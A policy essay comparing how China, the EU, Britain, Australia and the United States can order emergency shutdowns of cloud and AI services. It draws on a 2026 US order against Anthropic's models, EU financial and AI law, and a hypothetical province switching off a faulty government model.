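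The US Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under US export controls, which suggests that the existing controls may not cover it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government, finding the framework plausible on its face because answers that help someone build a cyber weapon might themselves be controlled technology. But that was the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which named the models rather than any category of answers. The authority for so broad an order now looks weak, although no court has ruled on it.

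### Restoration without a ruling

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce's letter did not mention any change for Fable. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, although Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts nineteen days of shutdown.

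Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, report that Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

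Legion filed its suit on 23 June, eleven days after the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company dropped the case once the government withdrew the directive. The legal questions therefore remain open for the next company that receives such a letter.

Another dispute suggests how long an answer might take. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge in California found this to be unlawful retaliation, Kelley (2026) reported on 28 August in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. American judges will evidently examine a national security decision about an AI company, but the first ruling took about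 five months.

### A directing state in the West

The June order had much in common with the Chinese practice described earlier. An official acted on uncertain authority, gave no detailed reasons and did not have to show that the company had broken a rule. The company complied at once. Western governments, then, sometimes do more than inspect and fine companies.

The order also affected companies that had received no letter. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide release in July. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, other developers could hardly regard such requests as voluntary. The Cato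 Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, reached a similar conclusion and thought the informal process worse than formal licensing because companies have almost no way to dispute it. Kessler lent both arguments some support when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

The public argument was the biggest difference from the Chinese cases. Anthropic disputed the government's facts on the evening it complied, the press published the letter within four days, and a customer sued. DiDi and Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, promised to improve. As far as anyone can tell, the publicity did not restore the models any sooner, but it let customers and other developers see what had happened and judge whether it might happen to them.

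### Cloud services under EU law

Two EU laws matter most for a cloud provider. The first is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that each member state puts into national law. Large cloud providers are "essential entities" under it, and the authority in the country of their main EU establishment supervises them. A Polish hospital may therefore depend on a regulator in another country to supervise its cloud provider.

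Under Article 32, that authority can give binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, and can order the provider to warn customers about a serious threat. If these measures fail, it sets the provider a deadline. It can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for the service, or ask a court or another body to do so, only if the provider misses that deadline. A provider that doesn't need a certification or authorisation to operate could presumably keep running the service.

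The authority must explain its reasons in detail and normally let the provider comment first. If waiting for comments would hinder immediate action, the authority may act without them but must still explain its reasons.

The second law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers these customers as well as the technology provider. If a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the bank to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it regularly. The bank must also identify alternatives and work out how to move its data and services to them. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, so its supervisor can see which functions depend on which providers.

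EU financial supervisors also designate technology suppliers that are critical to the whole sector, and publish a list of them. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supplier can contest its designation before it becomes final. China's CII Regulations do not provide for a published list or for a chance to contest a designation before it becomes final.

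The supervisor of a critical supplier can inspect it and make recommendations, but cannot order it to close. Under Article 42, the supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. If the risk remains, national authorities may, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. They must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the banks' operations, and they must give the banks enough time to use their exit plans.

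Chinese law has no equivalent to this last requirement in its provision on unreviewed products. The requirement makes withdrawal careful but slow. In an emergency, such as a bank's cloud showing customers each other's accounts, the authorities would have to use other supervisory powers, or the bank would have to leave the provider on its own initiative. The exit plan would help in either case.

### AI models under the AI Act

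The EU's AI Act distinguishes two measures that people usually call withdrawal. "Withdrawing" an AI system means stopping suppliers from making it available, while "recalling" it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those already using it. Only a recall would count as an emergency withdrawal in the sense used here.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to evaluate an AI system when they have good reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or recall the system in its own country, and must then tell the Commission and the other member states why.

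Article 82 also covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with every rule. The authority must make the company remove the danger. In such a case, Chinese officials can rely only on generally worded provisions unless the danger has become an emergency.

The EU cannot use this advantage much yet. It amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 82 applies to few systems, and Article 79 has fewer duties that a company could breach.

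The Commission, not the member states, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Their developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 93 it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally has at least ten working days to comment first, except in urgent cases.

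### Britain and Australia

Since January 2025, Britain has had rules for critical third parties, the outside suppliers on which its financial system depends. The rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates in public regulations. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can direct a designated supplier to do or stop doing something, which would plausibly include switching off a faulty service. The supplier must also have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way and, where relevant, transferring it to someone else. Separately, the banks' regulator expects them to plan for a "stressed exit", in which a supplier fails suddenly.

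The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would give ministers a new power to direct regulated organisations, including cloud providers and data centres, when national security requires it. The bill passed the Commons and was due to enter committee in the Lords on 1 September 2026. According to a forecast by the compliance website compliancehub.wiki (2026), it would become law late in the year but have little practical effect until about 2028. Ministers probably could not use the new power in early December.

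Australia allows the most direct state action of the three. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the home affairs minister can authorise an order directing a company's response to a serious incident. If the incident is a cyberattack or similar and the company is unwilling or unable to respond, the minister can have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, intervene directly. That may include disconnecting computers from a network. The Act covers companies that store or process data for government or for other critical infrastructure, so it can apply to a cloud provider.

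The Australian minister can authorise an order or direct intervention only if the incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security and no other regulatory system could provide an effective response. The minister must consider how an order would affect the asset, and needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister for a direct intervention. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. A fault that made an AI model give poor advice would rarely meet these conditions, but if a cloud platform is hacked, the Australian government can intervene more directly than the CII Regulations expressly allow any Chinese agency to.

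### The regimes compared

| | China | EU | Britain (finance) | Australia | United States, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CAC, police, sector ministries or State Council | National authorities; Commission for general-purpose models | Bank of England and financial regulators | Home affairs minister, with two others for intervention | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | Incident, security risk, breach or emergency | Usually a breach or a risk left unresolved | Risk to the regulators' objectives | Serious incident with no other effective response | National security concern |
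| Speed | Two days after listing for DiDi's first order | Weeks or months, with urgent exceptions | Set in the direction | Immediate once authorised | Hours |
| Reasons | For formal penalties; little for informal requests | Required | Normally given | Company normally consulted first | No details of the concern |
| Court review | Available for formal orders, rarely quick | Guaranteed | Available | Available, but limited | Suit filed and dropped |
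| Exit or fallback planning | Banks and insurers; backups and drills for CII | Tested exit plans in finance; continuity plans elsewhere | Exit plans for banks, orderly ending for designated suppliers | Risk programmes; no general exit duty | None attached to the order |

China's speed advantage is smaller than one might expect. The fastest order in the table is American, and the Chinese examination restrictions were planned long in advance. The EU's usual procedures are clearly slower. A European authority can skip a hearing in an emergency, but it must still work out which law applies and be ready to defend its reasons in court.

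China more plausibly has an advantage in reach. Its regulators got competing chatbot companies to disable the same function during the same hours, whereas the American order stopped two models from one company and left rival models with apparently similar abilities online. Chinese officials can also act on a service through its owner or its state customers. In Europe, the provider, its customers and the AI model inside the service may each fall under a different authority, perhaps in different countries, and no single government is above all of those authorities.

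The EU and Britain do better than China on preparation, at least in finance. A bank that has tested its exit from a cloud provider can leave when ordered to, or earlier. Publishing the reasons for an order also lets other banks check whether they have the same fault. Chinese banks and insurers need exit strategies for outsourced technology too, so the difference is mostly in how much testing and public information the law requires.

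The gap narrows further outside finance. NIS2 requires a hospital to have backups, continuity plans and supplier management, but not a tested plan for leaving its cloud provider. If that provider had to shut down without notice, the hospital could be about as badly placed as a Chinese operator that had met its general duties under the CII rules.

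## The argument that state direction makes withdrawal easier

A defender of the claim could argue that when a cloud or AI service becomes dangerous, the harm can spread through banks, hospitals and ministries at once, so someone has to act for all of them. The Chinese state has designated its critical systems, chooses the heads of its largest state companies and can put great pressure on private ones. The defender could add that it can order a service shut down immediately, move the customers to a state-owned cloud and absorb the losses. A European regulator usually has to find a breach, hear the company's side and prepare to defend its reasons in court, and it has no cloud of its own to offer.

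The argument rests on five premises:

1. The state knows which systems are critical and what they depend on.
2. Officials can give an order quickly.
3. Operators obey the order.
4. The country can do without the service at a tolerable cost.
5. The people in charge want to stop it.

Withdrawal succeeds only if all five premises hold. If each held in 80% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not really independent, since a leadership that badly wants a service stopped will probably also get faster orders and better obedience. The argument requires state direction to make all five hold together more often than a supervisory regime would, but not to make any of them certain. It fails if state direction strengthens one premise by weakening another.

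### Knowing what depends on the service

Through the CII procedure, each protection department learns which systems in its sector are critical, and the MPS receives all the results. The state is trying to learn more than that about AI inside government. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning commission, tell provinces to bring their government models, computing and datasets onto one platform and into a "unified ledger". County governments should in principle use models from the level above them instead of building their own. The guidelines are a reference for departments, not a law, but a province that followed them could quickly find out which models its offices were using.

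Protection departments work sector by sector, and the CII Regulations do not require them to record that a payment system and a hospital call the same model. Shared suppliers are likely to become more common. A government plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models and for 1,000 industrial agents. If many of those agents run on the same few models, one fault could appear in steelworks and chemical plants overseen by different officials, each of whom might mistake it for a local problem.

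The MPS could look for shared suppliers by combining the information departments send it, and the provincial ledgers would help with government offices. But these ledgers count resources, so they would show that an office has access to a model, and perhaps how often it uses it, without showing whether a pension payment, for example, depends on the model's output. A supervisory regime can also collect this information, as the EU does through its banks' registers of technology contracts. State direction therefore has its clearest advantage in the government's own systems, which the state can inspect directly because it is the customer.

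### Giving the order

The best recent example of a fast withdrawal is OpenClaw, open-source agent software that state bodies restricted in 2026. It first appeared in November 2025, and early the next year it became so popular in China that hundreds of people queued outside a shop in Shenzhen for help installing it. In March, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices restricting its use within days of one another. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report, describes staff who could no longer install the software on office computers, or on personal phones connected to the company's network. The state acted as an employer and an owner, so it did not need to find that anyone had broken a law.

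Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said that Chinese regulators typically respond to new technologies with "extraordinary speed", but that people were adopting agents even faster, according to Mint's *China’s OpenClaw Frenzy Tests Xi’s Approach to Regulate AI*.

But some notices banned the software, while others only required approval before use. MIIT's vulnerability database published instructions for running it safely, and the central bank gave its own warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. A bank's technology manager might reasonably have wondered whether to remove the software or adjust its settings.

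This disagreement did little harm because few offices relied on OpenClaw. A dispute between agencies over a model used in several payment systems would matter much more, and it would have to go to the State Council or the Party leadership.

A defender can reply that the first step does not need agreement. Any one of several agencies can summon a company and ask it to switch off a function while the others are still deliberating, and no ministry is likely to hold out once the top leadership has decided. This is a good reply for obvious emergencies, but in less obvious ones the leadership first needs subordinates who are willing to report the problem accurately. The American order of June 2026 took effect within hours because a single department decided alone, which suggests that speed depends at least as much on who has to agree as on the type of state.

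### Obeying it

Chinese technology companies have usually complied with officials' public demands, and the managers of state companies owe their careers to the people giving the orders. Officials can also easily check whether a model on a central platform has been withdrawn by seeing if it still answers.

It is harder to know whether officials and managers report faults honestly. The most detailed evidence comes from *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018), a study of leaked emails from the propaganda department of one prefecture in south central China. The department wrote reports on online complaints that were making people angry. Pan and Chen identified 643 of these reports, covering 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014, and compared the reports the department sent up to the province with those it kept inside the prefecture.

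Complaints that accused the prefecture's government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about schools or pollution. The department was also less likely to forward accusations against counties whose officials had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, and more likely to forward those against counties without such ties. It protected officials mostly by leaving things out, so the reports that reached the province described real problems but were incomplete.

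A faulty AI model at first resembles pollution more than graft, so this evidence suggests that news of it might well reach higher officials. But if the fault raises awkward questions, such as who chose the supplier or who ignored an earlier warning, an official has a reason to call it a training problem and leave it out of the report. This is an extrapolation, because the study covers a single prefecture in a period before anybody used such models, although the motive it describes does not depend on the technology.

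Officials also adjust numbers that their superiors care about. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared local growth figures with official targets. Without manipulation, near misses should be about as common as near hits. But prefectures met or narrowly beat their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

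Sometimes the gap is much larger. Inner Mongolia admitted that its real industrial output for 2016 was 40% lower than it had reported, according to Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018). A study of Chinese cities, *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, found that exaggeration grows during a top official's first term, peaks in the last year of that term and improves the official's chances of promotion.

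Chinese leaders know about this problem and have ways around it. In the prefecture Pan and Chen studied, most complaints stayed online because people had posted them on websites that local officials could not censor. Citizens can also complain to an official's superiors. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. About a third answered, and a threat to complain to a higher level made an answer more likely.

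These channels work less well for AI, because people can only complain about harm they notice. Someone whose claim a model wrongly rejects may conclude that they did not qualify. Technical checks are a better safeguard, because a province that runs the platform can read its logs and test the answers without asking the offices anything. The guidelines call for real-time monitoring of accuracy and regular audits of the logs, which would be more useful in an emergency than another reporting duty.

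Superiors have to rely on what an office tells them about software on its own machines. Some of the OpenClaw notices instructed organisations to report any copies they had already installed. An employee who had installed one without permission had good reason to delete it and say nothing, which would still have achieved the notice's purpose. But an employee who depended on the software might have kept it and also said nothing.

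### Bearing the cost

A government that directs the whole system could plan withdrawals in advance, and the 2025 guidelines contain the beginnings of such a plan. They give models a "supportive" role in government work and suggest manual review or checks across several models where officials use AI to serve the public. An official who already reads everything the model produces can probably carry on without it, though more slowly.

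The way some provinces organise their models also makes withdrawal easier. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a sales presentation for government customers, describes how Zhejiang province provides the basic models centrally and departments connect to them through standard interfaces. The province's platform offers models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies, so an office could move to a different model without changing its cloud.

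But the guidelines do not include any instruction to keep a manual procedure, although they do require emergency plans for security and safety risks. They also discourage separate local models, on the grounds that these waste money and create "model silos". A local model is wasteful in normal operation but very useful if the central one has to stop. Centralisation lets an official switch off a model for a whole province, but the whole province then loses it.

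Offices may also lose the people who could do the work by hand. According to Alibaba Cloud, a government service centre in Shanghai's Xuhui district cut staff training from six months to two after it introduced a model, and a court's judges now spend almost 60% less time reading case files. Alibaba Cloud, as a vendor, has an incentive to choose flattering figures. But if they are roughly right, the service centre will soon have staff who never learned the rules without the model's help, and the court will have taken on more cases than its judges could read alone.

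The state can try to make up for this by lending staff from other departments, extending its own deadlines and paying people provisionally while their claims wait. These measures are sensible, but any government can take them. A directing state can perhaps move more staff at shorter notice, but it can't train a claims officer overnight. The fallback depends on rules and budgets approved long before the emergency. Ordinary financial rules already require banks in China and the EU to keep exit plans. State direction would make it easy to extend that duty to every operator, but the CII Regulations have not done so.

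### Wanting to stop it

The Chinese state seems to have stronger reasons than a private company to withdraw a harmful service. A company mostly loses money by withdrawing its product, while other people bear the harm if it stays in use. The state owns many of the hospitals and banks that would suffer, and its economic plans depend on people trusting AI, so one bad accident could damage the whole programme. Lu Wei, vice chairman of an industry group that the CAC supervises, made this case in an article that Mint republished from Barron's, arguing that strong security protects innovation rather than holding it back.

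However, the state has also promised to spread AI very quickly. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, set national targets. The provincial-level city of Chongqing set its own in an action plan of December 2025 and a five-year plan of July 2026. MIIT added goals for networks and AI in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

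| Who set the target | Target | Year |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | Penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents above 70% | 2027 |
| State Council | The same measure above 90% | 2030 |
| Chongqing | Above 70% | 2026 |
| Chongqing | Above 80% | 2027 |
| Chongqing | Above 90%, and core AI industries worth more than RMB 250 billion | 2030 |
| MIIT | More than 30 high-value uses of AI in communications; fast city computing networks covering more than 75% | 2028 |
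| MIIT | Major breakthroughs in technologies that join AI and communications networks | 2030 |

The 70% and 90% figures refer to devices such as AI phones, connected cars and smart home appliances, and to software agents. They do not mean that 70% of companies or critical systems will run on AI. The State Council did not define the rate, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* takes it to mean daily use by more than 70% of people, but a city could instead count phones sold or companies with at least one agent.

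A vague target may still affect a decision to withdraw. If an official can count almost any deployment toward it, the official has a reason to start many and keep them all running until they are counted.

Chongqing's figures also show how targets grow as they pass from national to local government. The city wants to reach the national target for 2027 a year early and then exceed it. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains a similar pattern in targets for economic growth. In its model, officials compete for promotion and their superiors use targets to show what matters, so each level of government sets a higher target than the one above. Chongqing's AI plan fits this theory, though one city's plan cannot confirm it.

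Financial incentives also favour adopting AI over withdrawing it. When Chongqing evaluates its state-owned firms, it treats any AI spending they book as research as if it were profit, so managers can spend on AI without hurting their results. A Shenzhen funding guide for 2025 offers developers up to RMB 5 million for an AI product that government offices put into use. Shenzhen's list of AI uses in government includes a service that would advise about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes and draft their applications for arbitration. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* reports that in December 2025 a district of Guangzhou opened a bureau whose only job is to develop AI. Its staff would probably have little reason to shut AI services down.

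The central government is also a large investor. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of SASAC told central state companies to become key providers of AI computing. In June, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about RMB 2 trillion (295 billion US dollars) on data centres over five years. The state would therefore own much of the hardware, use many of the services and judge its officials partly by how widely they had spread those services.

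It is less clear how much officials' careers depend on this. Pang, Keng and Zhang note in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour* that tests of the "promotion tournament", the theory that local leaders rise by outperforming one another, have produced very different results. It is therefore not safe to assume that every mayor will protect a bad model to win promotion. But the subsidies and evaluation rules do not depend on that theory. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China was giving development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

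The best argument that state direction makes withdrawal easier is that a leadership that has made up its mind can override vested interests faster than a divided one. The case of OpenClaw partly supports this. Central agencies restricted the software even though Shenzhen's Longgang district was consulting on subsidies of up to RMB 2 million for applications built on it, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were promoting compatible tools. In a system with more independent courts and legislators, those companies might have delayed the restrictions for months.

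But OpenClaw was foreign, only a few months old and free to download, and no national leader had promised that it would succeed. The restrictions covered only state offices, so the companies could keep selling to everyone else. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the craze had faded and the United States had more copies running than China, but this may be because people lost interest rather than because of the restrictions. A fairer test would be the withdrawal of a Chinese model that the leadership had publicly praised and installed in its own ministries, but no such case is on record.

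The reply also covers only what happens after the leadership decides. China's leadership took nearly three years to end the zero-COVID policy, though the travel code was then shut down overnight. A divided government is slower to carry out a decision, but it may reach one sooner because opposition parties, courts and newspapers benefit from exposing failures. They don't always succeed, and Britain's Post Office kept prosecuting branch managers for years on evidence from a faulty accounting system.

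The central government has at least noticed the danger of excessive enthusiasm. The guidelines for government models warn departments against forced use and the blind pursuit of technological leadership. AI Plus calls for rules that tolerate errors in trials of new applications. If officials can in practice admit that a trial has failed without being punished, they will have less reason to hide the failure.

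### Forty offices and one model

A hypothetical case shows how the premises work together. A province runs a model on its government cloud, and forty offices use it in three ways.

| Offices | What the model does | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Drafts letters and finds documents | Staff do it themselves from the same day |
| 9 | Checks applications before an official decides | Staff check by hand and clear the backlog in three weeks |
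| 3 | Sorts benefit claims automatically | Nobody remembers the old procedure, and rebuilding it takes four months |

In early March an update causes the model to misread a rule on disability allowances and mark valid claims as incomplete. The older version has a security flaw, so the province cannot safely go back to it.

The longest delay comes first, and it comes from how officials report the problem, not from their legal powers. A county official sees that more people are complaining but has just described the system to the city as a success, so the official tells staff to help applicants fill in their forms again. The city passes on the number of complaints but not the suspicion that the model is to blame. Ten weeks go by before a hospital social worker's online post about the rejected claims spreads and the provincial data bureau looks at the logs, finding the fault that afternoon.

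Its engineers could cut the connection in ten minutes. The head of the bureau hesitates because the claims offices answer to the civil affairs department, and another user, a tax office, reports to the national tax administration, not the province. The provincial leaders meet two days later and agree to stop the model.

They also want to know what else will stop. The ledger lists only 31 connections for the forty users, because ten county offices share one through their city. Finding all forty and asking what each uses the model for takes another eight days. The bureau could have stopped the model first and asked afterwards, but it did not know whether an ambulance service was among the users.

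Then the engineers switch the model off, and every office loses the platform at once. No company objects, and nobody goes to court. But two offices had put copies on their own servers, where the province's shutdown has no effect. One office reports its copy. At the other, the person who installed the copy without approval does not report it, and inspectors find it five weeks later.

The 28 drafting offices hardly notice the change. The three claims offices are in serious trouble, so the province lends them staff and pays provisional allowances until they have rebuilt their procedure. The model ran for more than eleven weeks after the fault appeared, and the state's power to give orders saved time only in the last few days.

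Better preparation would have changed the result more than a stronger power. If the bureau had tested a sample of claims every week, it might have caught the fault in March. A record of what each office used the model for would have saved most of the eight days, and a yearly exercise without the model would have shown that the claims offices had no fallback. Both a directing state and a legislature can order all three measures.

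Centralisation makes this withdrawal quicker but more disruptive. If the forty offices had bought models from different suppliers, the fault might have reached only a few of them, but the province would have needed longer to find those offices. If the suppliers had all built on the same underlying model, the province would also have had to send each supplier a separate order.

### When stopping is too easy

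If officials can easily stop services, they can also easily stop the wrong ones. Suppose they monitor 1,000 services, of which ten become dangerous in a given year. Their tests catch nine of the ten but also falsely flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50 services. If officials stop every flagged service, about 50 of the 59 stops will be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a stop means an afternoon without photo answers, but not when it leaves three benefits offices unable to work.

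Even afterwards, it can be hard to say whether a stop was a mistake, as the dispute over the American order of June 2026 showed.

Officials may also stop a service for their own reasons. There seems to be no good study of how Chinese officials have used powers over AI in this way, but Pan and Chen found similar behavior in a prefecture that censored complaints about official wrongdoing on its own websites. An AI service that helps citizens write complaints, or advises workers in disputes with a large local employer, could annoy the same sort of official, who could stop it just by calling it unsafe.

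Attackers could use the switch too. In the invented province, anyone who stole the engineers' credentials could disconnect forty offices in ten minutes. The bureau can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, though this would make shutdowns somewhat slower.

If companies expect officials to close the whole service whenever they report a fault, they will report fewer faults. A state that stops services too readily would then learn of dangerous ones later, and its ability to stop them quickly would be less useful.

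Officials can avoid much of this by making the first step small and temporary. One official might have the power to disable a single function for 48 hours, while any longer or wider shutdown would require a second authority's agreement and written reasons. A false alarm would then disable one function for two days, and officials could still respond to a real emergency within hours.
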